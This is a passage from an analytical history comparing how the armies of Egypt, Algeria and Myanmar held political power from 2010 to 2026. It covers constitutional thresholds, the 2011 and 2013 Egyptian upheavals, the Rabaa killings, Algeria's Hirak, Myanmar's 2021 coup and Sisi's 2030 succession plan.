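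Empty seats don't help the elected members. If parliament has N members, including all 166 officers, the N − 166 elected members need more than three-quarters of N. That is possible only if N is greater than 664, the most the constitution allows. After the 2010 election, five seats stayed empty. The 493 elected members would have needed 495 votes even if the threshold were based on only the 659 filled seats.

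One officer could vote with the elected members, but the commander-in-chief selects these officers and can replace them. In 2015 the governing party proposed a bill to lower the threshold to 70 percent, or 465 votes, which the elected members could reach without the officers. The bill won 388 votes and failed. In March 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party, then in government, tried to delete a clause that leaves parliament's work on defense mainly to a committee of officers. ConstitutionNet's *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020) records 412 votes in favor, 87 fewer than the 499 needed in a full parliament.

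The referendum is a second barrier, because passing it requires yes votes from more than half of all eligible voters. At 70 percent turnout, more than 71 percent of those voting would have to say yes. The junta set a far easier test in 2008 for its own constitution, which needed only a turnout above half and a majority of the votes cast. In principle, just over a quarter of the electorate could have approved it.

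The officers' quarter of the seats also helps parties the army favors control the joint parliament, which takes 333 votes. With the officers' 166, a friendly party needs only 167 of the 498 elected seats, about a third, while a party the army opposes needs 333, or two-thirds. A quarter of either house can also bring charges to impeach the president, so the officers in one house could start the process without any elected members. They would need many elected members to finish it, since removal takes two-thirds of each house.

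These legal powers gave officers much more certainty than Algeria's generals had. They did not have to find a new front man every few years or worry that he would ally himself with the intelligence chief. But the powers were public, and the opposition made repealing them its main demand. Mediène's influence over Bouteflika was not written in any law, so nobody could campaign to repeal it.

### The election of 2010 and Thein Sein's government

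Before the election the junta published laws that barred anyone serving a sentence from belonging to a party. To take part, the NLD would have had to expel Aung San Suu Kyi, who was under house arrest, and it boycotted the vote instead. Some of its members disagreed, formed the National Democratic Force and won 12 seats.

The junta's mass association had become the Union Solidarity and Development Party, and about twenty members of the government, including the prime minister, Thein Sein, left the army to run as its candidates. On 7 November 2010 the party won nearly four-fifths of the seats. Foreign observers and journalists could not enter the country, and local monitors reported intimidation and bribery. The junta released Aung San Suu Kyi six days after the vote, too late for her to affect the result.

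Thein Sein became president on 30 March 2011. The junta dissolved itself, its leader Than Shwe retired, and Min Aung Hlaing took command of the army. Most of the new ministers were retired or serving officers, and few people outside the country expected much change. But in August Thein Sein met Aung San Suu Kyi, and in September he suspended the Myitsone dam, a $3.6 billion project that would have sent most of its electricity to China. He released hundreds of political prisoners, legalized trade unions and loosened censorship. He also had the party law changed so that the NLD could register, and in April 2012 it won 43 of the 44 by-elections it entered.

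### From strength or from need?

Many observers think the generals opened up the political system because they felt secure. They had published their plan in 2003 and carried it out in order over seven years, without speeding it up in response to protests or a cyclone. By 2010 they had a constitution that elected politicians could not change, a party with a huge membership, growing income from natural gas and a far larger army than in 1988. Troops had obeyed orders to fire on protesters in 2007. This fits Melissa Crouch's view that the generals drafted the constitution to contain a possible transition. They would probably not have released their most popular opponent if they had feared losing everything.

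Other observers think the generals acted from need. The country was among the poorest in Asia and had fallen far behind Thailand and Vietnam. American and European sanctions kept out Western investors and loans, so the junta depended increasingly on China for money, weapons and diplomatic protection. Officers who had spent their early careers fighting Chinese-backed communists disliked this dependence. In 2005 pressure from its neighbors led Myanmar to give up its turn to chair ASEAN. Western governments had asked for many of the changes Thein Sein made early on, and they rewarded him quickly. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, visited in late 2011, and the United States began lifting sanctions in 2012.

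Economic need alone cannot explain the timing. Myanmar was already poor and under American sanctions in 2003 and 2007, and the junta held firm both times. The military's strength explains the constitution, the election and the handover, which were all in its road map, but the road map did not call for halting a Chinese dam or inviting the NLD into parliament.

Than Shwe's age may matter as much as either. He was in his late seventies, and he knew how the army treated former leaders. In 2002 his junta had arrested Ne Win's son-in-law and grandsons for plotting a coup, and Ne Win died under house arrest that December. In 2004 Than Shwe purged his own prime minister, Khin Nyunt. If he had handed all his powers to one successor, that man could have done the same to him. Instead he divided them between a president, an army chief and a parliament, and left a clause granting him immunity. There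 is no direct evidence of his motives, but fear of a successor would explain why he built a system with several centers of power, which the army did not need just to stay in charge.

The most likely explanation combines these. The generals could safely hand over the government because the constitution protected the army, and Thein Sein used his freedom as president to deal with the country's poverty and isolation. But he could not override the army's reserved powers. In December 2011 he ordered the army to stop attacking rebels in Kachin State, in the north, but the fighting continued. Under section 20 of the constitution, the commander-in-chief is the supreme commander of the armed forces, and the president has no place in the chain of command.

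The ruling party's power was limited too. Its acting chairman, Shwe Mann, a former general who was also speaker of parliament, had grown close to Aung San Suu Kyi and allowed the 2015 vote on lowering the threshold for constitutional amendments. One night that August, security forces surrounded the party's headquarters, and by morning he was no longer acting chairman.

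## 2011 to 2021: Civilian leaders fall and the armies stay

In 2011 and 2012 all three armies seemed to be leaving politics. Crowds brought down Mubarak in February 2011, and in June 2012 Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi, a civilian from the Muslim Brotherhood. Myanmar's junta dissolved itself, and Aung San Suu Kyi entered parliament. Algeria changed less, but Bouteflika lifted the nineteen-year-old state of emergency, and in May 2012 he told an audience in Sétif that his generation's time was over.

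Optimism about Egypt peaked in August 2012, when Morsi retired the army's two most senior commanders. MERIP's *Egyptian Politics Upended* (2012) described the military as "poised to quit formal politics", and El Fegiery's *Crunch Time for Egypt's Civil-Military Relations* (2012) said the Brotherhood had apparently won its power struggle with the generals. Hope for Myanmar lasted longer. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Dorsey and Cruz-del Rosario, December 2015) suggested that the Myanmar army's controlled opening might offer the most relevant lesson of all the transitions it compared. By February 2021 a former general was president of Egypt, Algeria's generals had replaced one civilian president with another, and Myanmar's army chief had arrested the elected government.

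### Why Egypt's generals let Mubarak fall

Three days after the protests began on 25 January 2011, crowds drove the police off the streets of Cairo and Mubarak sent in the army. The troops mostly held their fire. On 10 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met without Mubarak, its head, and announced that it would stay in session. The next day he resigned and the council took power. Ottaway told Bloomberg TV that same day that the regime had "sacrificed" him (Ottaway 2011, *Egypt's Regime `Sacrificed' Mubarak*).

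The army's choice surprised many people because, as MERIP's *Why the Egyptian Army Didn’t Shoot* (2013) points out, senior officers had done well under the regime and could expect lucrative jobs in retirement.

One explanation is rivalry. Dissent's *Soldiers Without Generals* argues that the army had become the least privileged of three ruling partners, behind the police and the National Democratic Party, and saw the revolt as a chance to overtake them. Mubarak's generosity to the Interior Ministry and his son Gamal's rise make this plausible. Sayigh and Toronto make a similar argument about the whole region. In their view, protesters could topple presidents in Egypt in 2011 and Algeria in 2019 because the generals already saw those presidents as a threat to their interests.

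The generals also had reason to doubt that conscripts would fire on crowds who hugged them and chanted that the army and the people were "one hand". The United States, which paid for much of their equipment, was urging restraint. These explanations are hard to separate because each gave the generals a reason to let Mubarak go in February 2011.

Sources also disagree about how far ahead the generals had planned. ISPU's *The Tyrant Is Dead, Long Live the Military* argues that they choreographed the president's removal and allowed some disorder in Cairo so that the public would value the army as the keeper of order. MERIP's 2012 article argues that they had no master plan and only looked cunning in retrospect. Events over the following sixteen months support MERIP's view. The council promised to leave within six months, then kept postponing the handover. It allowed a parliamentary election in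 which Islamist parties won about 70 percent of the seats. In the presidential runoff, Ahmed Shafik, a former air force commander, lost to Morsi by about three percentage points.

### A presidency without an army

On 14 June 2012, two days before the runoff, the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the law under which Egyptians had elected their parliament, and the generals dissolved it. On 17 June, as voting ended, they issued the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces' *Constitutional Declaration* (2012), which stripped the presidency of most of its power over them:

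- The council's existing members would decide everything that concerned the armed forces, including who commanded them.
- The council's head would hold the powers of commander-in-chief and defence minister until Egypt had a new constitution.
- The president needed the council's approval to declare war or to use troops against unrest at home.
- The council would make the laws until voters elected a new parliament.
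- If anything stopped the assembly that was drafting the constitution, the council would appoint another within a week.

The next day, Brown (2012) wrote in *An Instant Analysis of Egypt's New Constitution* that the decree "really does complete the coup". The decree lasted eight weeks. On 5 August gunmen killed sixteen soldiers in the Sinai, which embarrassed the high command. A week later Morsi retired the defence minister, Tantawi, and the chief of staff, Sami Anan. He also cancelled the June decree and took the council's legislative and executive powers (Messieh 2012, *President Mohamed Morsi’s Constitutional Declaration*). He made the head of military intelligence, Abdel-Fattah al-Sisi, the new defence minister.

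Morsi had no right to do any of this under the June decree, and he succeeded because the remaining generals let him. Sisi's generation gained promotion, and the army lost two elderly commanders whom many protesters blamed for the killings of the previous autumn. This was probably, at least in part, a change of personnel that suited the army, though observers took it for a civilian victory.

Morsi then tried hard to keep the officers content, and the 2012 constitution was generous to them. Political scientists had advised new civilian leaders to control soldiers through measures such as appeasing them, monitoring them, promoting sympathetic officers and punishing others. *Civil-Military Relations in the Middle East* (Abd Rabou, 2016) observes that Morsi followed most of this advice and still fell easily. He fell partly because he alarmed the generals on matters they considered their own. *Algeria's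 Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, 2019) mentions his talks with militants in the Sinai and his threats toward Ethiopia and Syria. He also lost much of his public support, especially after November 2012, when he put his decrees beyond the reach of the courts.

On 30 June 2013 enormous crowds demanded an early presidential election. Sisi gave the politicians 48 hours to settle the crisis, and on 3 July he removed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed the head of the Constitutional Court, Adly Mansour, as interim president. Many Egyptians welcomed the coup.

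### The killings at Rabaa

Morsi's supporters set up two protest camps in greater Cairo, the larger in Rabaa al-Adawiya Square. On 8 July soldiers fired on a separate sit-in outside the Republican Guard headquarters and killed 61 people. On 14 August the police, with the army's help, attacked Rabaa from all five main entrances. The operation lasted about twelve hours, and for most of the day the protesters had no safe way out. Snipers fired at people trying to reach the hospital.

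Human Rights Watch's *All According to Plan* (2014), based on a year's investigation and interviews with more than 200 witnesses, gives several counts of the dead.

| Source of the count | Deaths at Rabaa |
|---|---|
| Forensic Medical Authority, November 2013 | 627 |
| National Council for Human Rights, a semi-official body, March 2014 | 624 civilians |
| Human Rights Watch, deaths it documented | 817 |
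| Human Rights Watch, likely total | more than 1,000 |

The official figures are almost certainly too low. Researchers and lawyers found bodies in morgues and hospitals that the authorities had not counted, and survivors gave evidence of 246 more possible deaths. Eight policemen also died at Rabaa. Some protesters were armed, but the interior minister reported that only fifteen guns were captured in a camp that he said held more than 20,000 people. Nine days before the attack, his officials had told human rights groups to expect up to 3,500 deaths. Over July and August, security forces killed more than 1,150 demonstrators.

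The police led the assault at Rabaa. Soldiers guarded the entrances, drove some of the bulldozers and opened a neighboring base to snipers. This let the army take part in the repression without asking large numbers of conscripts to shoot.

Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, argues that an army's behavior depends partly on how its ruler has kept it loyal. Officers from the ruler's own sect or ethnic group usually defend him, as in Syria. Armies that he has neglected in favor of rival forces usually abandon him, as in Tunisia. Where he has shared money and influence with the officers, as in Egypt and Algeria, the generals could do either, depending on how the protesters behave, what foreign suppliers want and what happened the last time the army faced protests. Grewal thinks Egypt's generals, who held back in 2011, joined in the mass killing of 2013 because of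 their experience since 2011 and the threat to their interests.

The protesters' demands also mattered. In 2011 they wanted to remove Mubarak, whom the generals could spare, but those who protested after the 2013 coup wanted to restore Morsi, who would have had good reason to put the generals on trial for overthrowing him.

Egyptians approved a new constitution in January 2014, by 98 percent on an official turnout of 39 percent. For two presidential terms, it let the president appoint a defence minister only with the Supreme Council's approval. Risa Brooks, in Sayigh and Toronto's collection, writes that Mansour's decrees also made the defence minister head of the council instead of the president. The constitution kept the army's budget to a single published figure and let military courts try civilians who attacked army property. The generals had tried to take these reserved powers by decree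 in 2012. Sisi then left the army, ran for president and won with an official 97 percent.

### Algeria: the president breaks the intelligence service

In Algeria the army chief first gained power at the expense of the intelligence service, Mediène's Department of Intelligence and Security (DRS). The DRS kept files on powerful people and investigated corruption among senior officers, so it could push a general into retirement. Bouteflika had relied on it in 2004, but its Sonatrach investigation had also embarrassed him.

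In January 2013 militants seized a gas plant at In Amenas, and about forty hostages died, which hurt the DRS's reputation. That September Bouteflika moved several of its branches, including the investigators who had worked on Sonatrach, to the control of the army chief, Gaid Salah. Bouteflika retired Mediène in 2015. A few months later he dissolved the DRS and gave its remaining work to a smaller body under the presidency, run by another general, Bachir Tartag.

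Bouteflika had removed a rival, but he had also destroyed the only organization that could have counterbalanced the army chief. This loss mattered more because a stroke in 2013 had left him almost completely paralyzed. His circle still had him re-elected in 2014 and nominated him for a fifth term in February 2019.

On 22 February huge crowds marched in protest, and they returned every Friday for over a year, until the pandemic stopped them. Algerians called the protests the Hirak, which means "movement". The Hirak had no leaders for the police to arrest, and it stayed peaceful. The prime minister, Ahmed Ouyahia, reminded marchers of 1991. When some of them gave roses to policemen, he said that Syria's troubles had started with roses too.

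Gaid Salah owed his position to Bouteflika and at first supported him. On 26 March he changed sides and called for the president's removal under article 102 of the constitution, which covers a president too ill to govern. On 2 April he demanded his immediate removal, and Bouteflika resigned two hours later.

Gaid Salah then turned on Bouteflika's circle. In May a military judge jailed the president's brother Saïd, Mediène and Tartag, and in September a military court sentenced each to fifteen years for conspiring against the army and the state. Two former prime ministers, including Ouyahia, received long sentences for corruption that December. After Tartag's dismissal, Gaid Salah had also put what remained of the intelligence service under the defence ministry. Belkacem Elguettaa, in the same collection as Brooks, says this violated the constitution.

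### What Algerian soldiers expected

Sharan Grewal, an American political scientist, and two colleagues surveyed Algerians during the protests. An in-person survey would have been dangerous, because the authorities had kept the local partner of another polling project under house arrest for more than a year. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, some aimed at users interested in the military, and paid each one less than a dollar in phone credit.

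*Algeria's Uprising* reports the first results of a survey that more than 9,000 people answered between April and July 2019. They included 4,249 civilians who had protested and 1,727 current or former military personnel. Common soldiers and junior officers agreed with protesters on most questions about Bouteflika and the political system. Senior officers were more cautious, though the sample contained only 90 of them.

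| Share who agreed | Protesters | Senior officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a complete change of the political system | 82% | 58% |
| Thought democracy better than other systems, despite its flaws | 61% | 48% |
| Wanted an investigation of the army's conduct in the 1990s | 58% | 33% |
| Wanted Gaid Salah removed | 29% | 10% |

The lower ranks did not side with the protesters on everything. A soldier could welcome Bouteflika's departure and still want generals to decide who replaced him. Between 45 and 50 percent of military respondents wanted the army to referee politics, compared with about 30 percent of civilians, and junior officers held this view about as often as senior ones.

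The survey kept running until February 2020. For his 2023 article, Grewal started with 3,993 respondents who reported military experience. He discarded those who didn't know that a sergeant outranks a corporal and those whose answers were inconsistent, for instance because they were too young for their claimed rank. That left 2,235, about a third of them on active duty. He asked what the army would do if ordered to repress the protesters, and 73.5 percent expected it to refuse, while 10.5 percent expected it to obey.

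An experiment within the survey tested what might change the minds of 1,659 of these people. One group read nothing beforehand, and four others each read a different reminder.

- **The chant that the army and the people are brothers** made conscripts about 10 points more likely to expect restraint. Among volunteers it had the opposite effect, by about 8 points.
- **The opposition's call for democratic control of the armed forces** made officers, though not common soldiers, expect less restraint.
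- **Russia's concern about the protests** lowered expectations of restraint by about 7 points. Russia is Algeria's main arms supplier.
- **The United Nations' support for a democratic transition** had no effect.

Memories of the civil war also mattered. About 45 percent of respondents now opposed the 1992 coup and 12 percent supported it, and those who opposed it were slightly less likely to expect repression.

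These people chose to answer an advertisement, most had left the army, and they were predicting what other soldiers would do. No general gave the order, so nobody knows whether the troops would have refused it. Gaid Salah could not know either, and that doubt may have been enough to restrain him. The same doubt may have emboldened the crowds. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (Cebul and Grewal, 2022) found that reminding Algerians that most of their soldiers are conscripts made them less afraid of repression and more willing to protest.

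Despite this restraint, the police arrested hundreds of people, usually away from the marches. The 2019 report had called the official plan for the transition "untenable", and the authorities cancelled a presidential election planned for 4 July after only two little-known candidates came forward. They then rescheduled it for 12 December, when four of the five candidates were former ministers. Official turnout was just under 40 percent, the lowest in any Algerian presidential election until then, and Tebboune won with 58 percent. Gaid Salah died of a heart attack eleven days later, and Chanegriha succeeded him with the army's position intact.

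### Sacrificing the man in front

Egypt's generals in 2011 and Algeria's in 2019 kept power in the same way. They had governed behind a president, who received most of the public anger. When that anger became dangerous, they removed him, took credit for it and arrested some of his associates. They then set the date and rules of the next election. Protesters had demanded an end to the whole regime, but the generals remained in power.

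The technique depends on the public blaming someone other than the people who command the troops. An army that rules behind a civilian facade has arranged this in advance. The technique also works best if the army has stayed out of the repression, since generals who have just shot protesters cannot easily present themselves as their allies. In both countries the police had done most of the unpopular work.

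In the short run, removing Bouteflika worked well for the army. Grewal and colleagues found that only 24 percent of their respondents wanted Gaid Salah removed, and suggested that his part in Bouteflika's fall had made him more popular. Elguettaa cites the Arab Index, a regional opinion survey, in which trust in Algeria's army reached 87 percent in mid-2020. Some respondents may have been afraid to say they distrusted it. But by the autumn of 2019, marchers were chanting for a "civilian, not military state". They had understood that the generals were in charge, and the generals could no longer deflect blame onto Bouteflika.

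The punishment was often temporary. Egypt's highest appeals court acquitted Mubarak in 2017 of responsibility for the deaths of protesters, and when he died in 2020 the army gave him a military funeral. An Algerian military court acquitted Mediène, Tartag and Saïd Bouteflika of conspiracy in January 2021, about a year after Gaid Salah's death. These outcomes might reassure a general who agrees to serve as the next front man.

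Myanmar's army had tried something similar in 1988, when Ne Win and Sein Lwin resigned within three weeks of each other, but the protests continued. In 2021 the army had no ally in office to give up, because the country's civilian leader was a popular rival.

### Myanmar's shared government

The NLD won 390 of parliament's 498 elected seats in November 2015. The army's party, the Union Solidarity and Development Party, won 41, which left it far short of a majority even with the officers' votes.

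Myanmar's army let the National League for Democracy take office. The constitution barred Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency, so she chose a loyal friend, Htin Kyaw, for the job, and in April 2016 her party created the post of state counsellor for her. The officers in parliament protested but could not block an ordinary law. Ko Ni, the lawyer widely credited with the idea for the post, also wanted to replace the constitution. In January 2017 a gunman shot him dead at Yangon's airport. The police named a retired lieutenant colonel as the organizer but never caught him.

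For five years the army and Aung San Suu Kyi's government shared power without trusting each other. The army kept its three ministries and its companies, and continued its wars. The government reportedly never convened the National Defence and Security Council, so the generals' majority there was of little use to them. But Aung San Suu Kyi did not challenge the army over the Rohingya, and in December 2019 she defended Myanmar against a charge of genocide at the International Court of Justice. The army now had a famous civilian to defend its conduct to the rest of the world, much as Algeria's generals had with Bouteflika.

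Attempts to amend the constitution failed, as its drafters had intended. One of the NLD's proposals in 2020 would have cut the officers' share of seats in stages, from 25 percent to 5 percent by the 2030s. In a July 2019 poll, 80 percent of respondents wanted the constitution to be easier to amend, but the officers still voted as the commander-in-chief wished.

### How the generals stretched the emergency clause

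The NLD won again on 8 November 2020, taking 396 seats to 33 for the army's party. The army alleged fraud and eventually claimed to have found about 10.5 million suspect votes. Myanmar has no central voter register, only about 46,000 separate lists, so mistakes were likely. The election commission found no mistakes large enough to affect the result, and independent observers judged the result credible.

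On 11 January, 203 members of parliament, 160 of them officers, asked for a special session on the fraud claims. The speaker refused. On 1 February, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested President Win Myint, Aung San Suu Kyi and other leaders. The army said it was following the constitution, but Noel's *Unconstitutionality of the 2021 Military Coup in Myanmar* finds a fault in each step.

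1. Only a president can declare a national emergency, so the generals treated Win Myint's detention as a vacancy. The constitution allows an acting president after a "resignation, death, permanent disability or any other cause". They filed criminal charges against him only two days later, for breaking pandemic and campaign rules.
2. The vice-president from the army, Myint Swe, became acting president and consulted the security council. Only its military members attended, since the army had detained some of the others. For a lesser, local emergency the constitution explicitly permits such a meeting. For a national one it does not.
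3. Myint Swe had to show that somebody was trying to seize sovereignty by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means". He said that the commission's handling of the election met this test.
4. He also had to inform parliament. The old one's term had ended the day before and the new one had not yet met, which is probably why the army chose that date.

Crouch (2021), in *The Illegality of Myanmar's Coup*, reaches the same conclusion. She notes that the army had also complained of bias because the president appoints the election commissioners, though the army's own constitution set up that arrangement.

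Some people accepted the army's reading. The National's *Myanmar's coup was legal and therein lies Aung San Suu Kyi's problem* argued that the coup was constitutional because the generals had written the rules that way. The army had a reasonable case on one point. Section 84 says that the speaker "shall" call a special session if a quarter of the members ask for one, and Noel and Crouch have to rely on other sections to explain why he could refuse. But refusing to call a session is hardly an insurgency. And if soldiers can create a vacancy by arresting the president, the requirement that a president sign the declaration does not restrain them.

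The constitution also treats an emergency as temporary. Crouch (2021), in *The Constitutional Fiction of Myanmar’s Coup*, pointed out that after a year of emergency rule the elected members could still have served the remaining four years of their term, and thought this might be the army's best way out. The generals instead annulled the election in July 2021 and kept extending the emergency until 2025, well past the two extensions the constitution normally allows.

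### Why overthrow an order that protected them?

Since the NLD could not touch the army's reserved powers, the army had, on paper, no need of a coup.

The commander-in-chief may have needed the coup more than the army did. Min Aung Hlaing was due to retire in July 2021, when he turned 65. The officers in parliament could nominate him for president, but they and the army's party together had only 199 of the 333 votes he would need to win. The constitution guaranteed the army's power but did not guarantee him a job or protect him from a successor. There is no direct evidence of his reasoning, and other generals may have resented a government that ignored their council and dismissed their complaints. But his personal motive explains the timing better than any new threat to the army does.

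The written guarantees could stop civilians from changing the rules, but they could not also make people vote for the army's party, and two landslides had shown the generals how little support they had. Crouch (2021), writing two days after the coup, called the constitution a "fig leaf" and found it ironic that the army apparently disliked how its own document worked. The coup taught civilians that the guarantees bound only them. The army's opponents had worked within the 2008 constitution for a decade, which had kept the powers it reserved for the army fairly safe. On 31 March 2021, after soldiers had killed hundreds of protesters, a committee of the elected members declared the constitution abolished.

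## 2019 to 2026: How the three armies hold power now

In April 2019, Algeria's generals forced out Bouteflika while Egypt's president was arranging to stay in office longer. Within two years, both countries had amended their constitutions to give their armies duties beyond defending the borders. Myanmar's army already had much stronger written powers than either army, and it has been fighting for control of the country since its 2021 coup.

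### Egypt's 2019 amendments

Egyptians approved constitutional amendments between 20 and 22 April 2019, with 89 percent of the vote on an official turnout of 44 percent. The amendments lengthened the presidential term from four years to six and kept the two-term limit. A clause that applied only to Sisi extended the term he was then serving to 2024 and let him stand once more. He won again in December 2023, and his present term runs until April 2030.

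Article 200 of Egypt's constitution had made the armed forces responsible for defending the country. Since 2019 it has also made them responsible for safeguarding the constitution and democracy and preserving the state's foundations and civilian character. The Supreme Council's right to approve the defence minister, which would have lapsed after two presidential terms, became permanent. In July 2020 parliament passed a law barring serving and retired officers from standing in any election without the council's consent. Another law that month gave every province a military adviser.

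Article 200 names no body to decide when the constitution is in danger and sets out no procedure, which makes it much vaguer than the emergency clause that Myanmar's generals stretched in 2021. Egypt's army removed Mubarak and Morsi without any such article, so it hardly needed one to act. The article is more useful as a justification, and Sisi used it that way in October 2026.

### Loyal parties with security sponsors

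Sisi has never led a party of his own, but several loyal parties support him. The largest is Mustaqbal Watan (Nation's Future), which grew out of a youth movement that backed him in 2014. Retired officers lead another, Humat al-Watan (Protectors of the Nation). Former ministers and businessmen launched a third, al-Gabha al-Wataniyya (the National Front), around the start of 2025. Security agencies sponsor all three, according to *Is Egypt's Sisi Really Stepping Down in 2030?* (Sallam, 2026).

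In the parliamentary election of November 2025, half of the elected seats went to closed party lists, and the only list that stood was shared by the loyal parties and their partners. Candidates for the other half complained so loudly of cheating that Sisi publicly asked the election authority to investigate, and it annulled the vote in 19 districts. Sayigh suspects that the security agencies wanted a parliament that seemed independent. Such a parliament could more credibly vote to let Sisi run again, if he chose to.

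### The Military Academy plan

On 17 October 2026, at a graduation ceremony at the Egyptian Military Academy, Sisi announced that he would leave office in 2030. He called the matter "completely settled" (Alashray 2026, *Egypt's Sisi says his presidency will end in 2030*, Reuters). He then proposed that the academy train the people from whom Egyptians would choose his successor.

Trainees would be 40 to 50 years old and hold doctorates from well-regarded universities. They would spend 30 months at the academy, learning how the Egyptian state works and how to preserve it. Egypt Independent's *Sisi proposes program to prepare candidates for Presidency* (2026) reports that Sisi spoke of groups of 200, 300 or 500 and promised that the academy would pay for everything. Saher, who writes the newsletter The Cairo Report, says in *Sisi's blueprint for Egypt after 2030* (2026) that ministers, members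 of parliament and provincial officials would come from the same courses, but that people with six years' experience as ministers would be exempt.

The course would take more than 7,500 hours, or nearly 58 hours a week for two and a half years, so qualifying would mean giving up any serious career. The age rule is also odd for Egypt, where no president has taken office in his forties.

The academy already trains many civilians, vetting applicants for government jobs and putting new recruits through military-style discipline and political instruction. Its sixth class of judicial trainees graduated on 17 September 2026. In *President El-Sisi Attends Judicial Training Batch (6) Graduation, Egyptian Military Academy*, the Presidency of the Arab Republic of Egypt said one aim of the academy's courses was to "immunize youth" against plots like those it alleges took place in 2011 and 2012. The academy's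 head became defence minister earlier in 2026.

Former soldiers, policemen and intelligence officers also fill many senior posts. Saher cites an estimate from *Counterrevolution in Egypt*, a book by the activist and scholar Hossam el-Hamalawy, that they received at least a quarter of senior government appointments between 2013 and 2020. Sisi's proposal would extend the army's influence by having it train civilians before they take top posts.

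### Why loyal parties might lose

Hesham Sallam, a political scientist who studies Egypt, thinks the plan would change how the regime manages elections. Since 2013 the regime has worked increasingly through civilian institutions, including parties that ran presidential candidates who were unlikely to win. To get on the ballot, a candidate has needed the support of twenty members of parliament or of 25,000 citizens in at least fifteen provinces. A party with enough seats could therefore nominate whomever it liked. Under Sisi's proposal, a military-sponsored body would first decide who was eligible.

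Sallam expects this to hurt opposition parties and retired generals. Sami Anan, the chief of staff whom Morsi dismissed in 2012, tried to run against Sisi in 2018, and the army arrested him. An upper age limit of 50 would rule out most retired generals like him without the army having to arrest them.

More surprisingly, he claims that even Mustaqbal Watan and the other loyal parties would have little part in choosing the president. He suggests that the regime fears competition among the agencies behind them. If military intelligence and the civilian intelligence service each had a party that could nominate a presidential candidate, a disagreement between them could become a contested election.

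El-Hamalawy reaches the opposite conclusion about the same agencies. In his view, the army, police and intelligence services overcame their old rivalries after the 2011 revolution. Earlier presidents had kept the intelligence branches apart so that they could not plot together, but under Sisi they coordinate through an informal committee that insiders call "The Cell". Both accounts could be right. Agencies that agree on repressing the opposition can still compete over land and contracts, as they do in Egypt, and they could also compete over the presidency, which is worth more than either.

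It is also unclear whether the plan would strengthen the generals or Sisi. Sallam expects more military control over elections, while Sayigh thinks Sisi wants to loosen the generals' hold on the succession. That depends on who would select the trainees. Sisi left the selection to a committee under the speaker of parliament, and its members are to include intellectuals, politicians and the ministers of higher education and justice. If Sisi picks the committee's members, he could use the academy to prepare a successor the high command did not choose.

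### What Sisi left open

Sisi did not explain how the academy's graduates would get onto the ballot. He also promised not to amend the constitution, which sets a minimum age of 40 for presidents but no maximum, and does not require a doctorate. But the constitution leaves other conditions for candidates to ordinary law, so parliament could probably add a maximum age or a doctorate requirement without an amendment. An excluded candidate could still argue in court that such a law made the constitutional right to stand meaningless.

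Election procedures must start at least 120 days before the term ends, so by early December 2029. To finish 30 months of training by then, the first class would have to begin by about June 2027.

Sisi has broken earlier pledges. He said before the 2014 election that he would not run, and then he ran. He later said that he would respect the two-term limit, but in 2019 he changed the rules, even though the 2014 constitution forbade amending the provisions on a president's re-election unless the amendment added guarantees. No Egyptian head of state has ever stepped down voluntarily, and *Egypt's transition paradox* (Sayigh, 2026) reports that El-Hamalawy finds it unimaginable that Sisi would.

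The announcement has had effects anyway. More than a month later, Sayigh found the president's supporters sharply divided. Some begged him to reconsider, while others praised the decision and began to talk openly about an Egypt without him. Chatham House's *Why has Egypt’s President Sisi said he will step down in 2030?* (2026) notes that he spoke amid deep economic difficulties, when a promise to leave might calm some of the public anger. But ambitious officers and officials now have a reason to look for the next patron, a risk for any ruler who announces when he will leave.

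### Algeria: more law for the army, less security for its commanders

Algerians voted on a new constitution on 1 November 2020. Official turnout was below 24 percent, and two-thirds of those who voted approved it. A sentence added to Article 30 makes the army responsible for defending the country's "vital and strategic interests". Like Egypt's Article 200, it does not specify who decides what those interests are. The constitution also lets the president send troops abroad with the consent of two-thirds of each house of parliament, although the army had for decades made a principle of not deploying abroad.

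The marchers of 2019 had demanded a civilian state, so the clause was close to the opposite of what they wanted. They had little chance to object because the pandemic had stopped the Friday marches, and when crowds returned in February 2021, the police broke them up within a few months. A decree of June 2021 widened the legal definition of terrorism to include attempts to change the system of government by unconstitutional means.

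In June 2024 Tebboune signed a decree that allows serving officers to take posts in civilian administration. Boumediene's governments also put soldiers into ministries, but Algeria had few trained civilians in the 1960s. It now has many unemployed graduates, so a shortage of administrators can't explain the decree.

Algeria's army chief of staff, Chanegriha, has also sat in the cabinet since November 2024, when he became minister delegate for defence. The post does not seem to make him answer to the president as other ministers do, since his predecessor, Gaid Salah, was deputy defence minister when he told President Bouteflika to step down.

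Tebboune does seem to have gained some power of his own. Africa Intelligence's *Abdelmadjid Tebboune's circle of faithful followers* (2026) describes how he built a group of loyal officials by negotiating with Chanegriha, who remains central to the system. Because Tebboune has to negotiate his appointments with the army chief, he has less power than his constitutional titles suggest, but he is more than a figurehead.

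Elections have given President Tebboune little independent strength. In September 2024 the election authority announced that he had won a second term with 95 percent of the vote. All three candidates' campaigns, including his own, complained about the figures, and the Constitutional Court cut his share to 84 percent. Only 23 percent of voters took part in the parliamentary election of June 2021, and the FLN still came first, with about a quarter of the seats. The Rio Times' *Algeria Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) reports that Algerians elected a new lower house in July 2026 and that the authorities scheduled local elections for 28 November.

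Senior commanders in Algeria often lose their jobs. At least five generals have run the domestic intelligence service since 2019. One of them, Wassini Bouazza, was removed and imprisoned in 2020. Another, Abdelkader Haddad, lost the post in May 2025 after less than a year and reportedly fled the country that September. His replacement, Abdelkader Aït Ouarabi, had served a prison sentence after a military court convicted him in 2015. In October 2026, Chanegriha installed Noureddine Haddad, a different general, as commander of the 1st Military Region, which covers the capital. Algérie Presse Service named the outgoing commander, Ali Sidane, but did not say why he was leaving.

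Outsiders know much more about these dismissals than about the reasons for them. Many of the explanations come from exiles or from media in Morocco, Algeria's main rival, and both have an interest in portraying the regime as chaotic. Whatever the reasons, an intelligence chief who lasts only a year or two cannot become as powerful as Mediène, who ran military intelligence for twenty-five years and could bargain with presidents.

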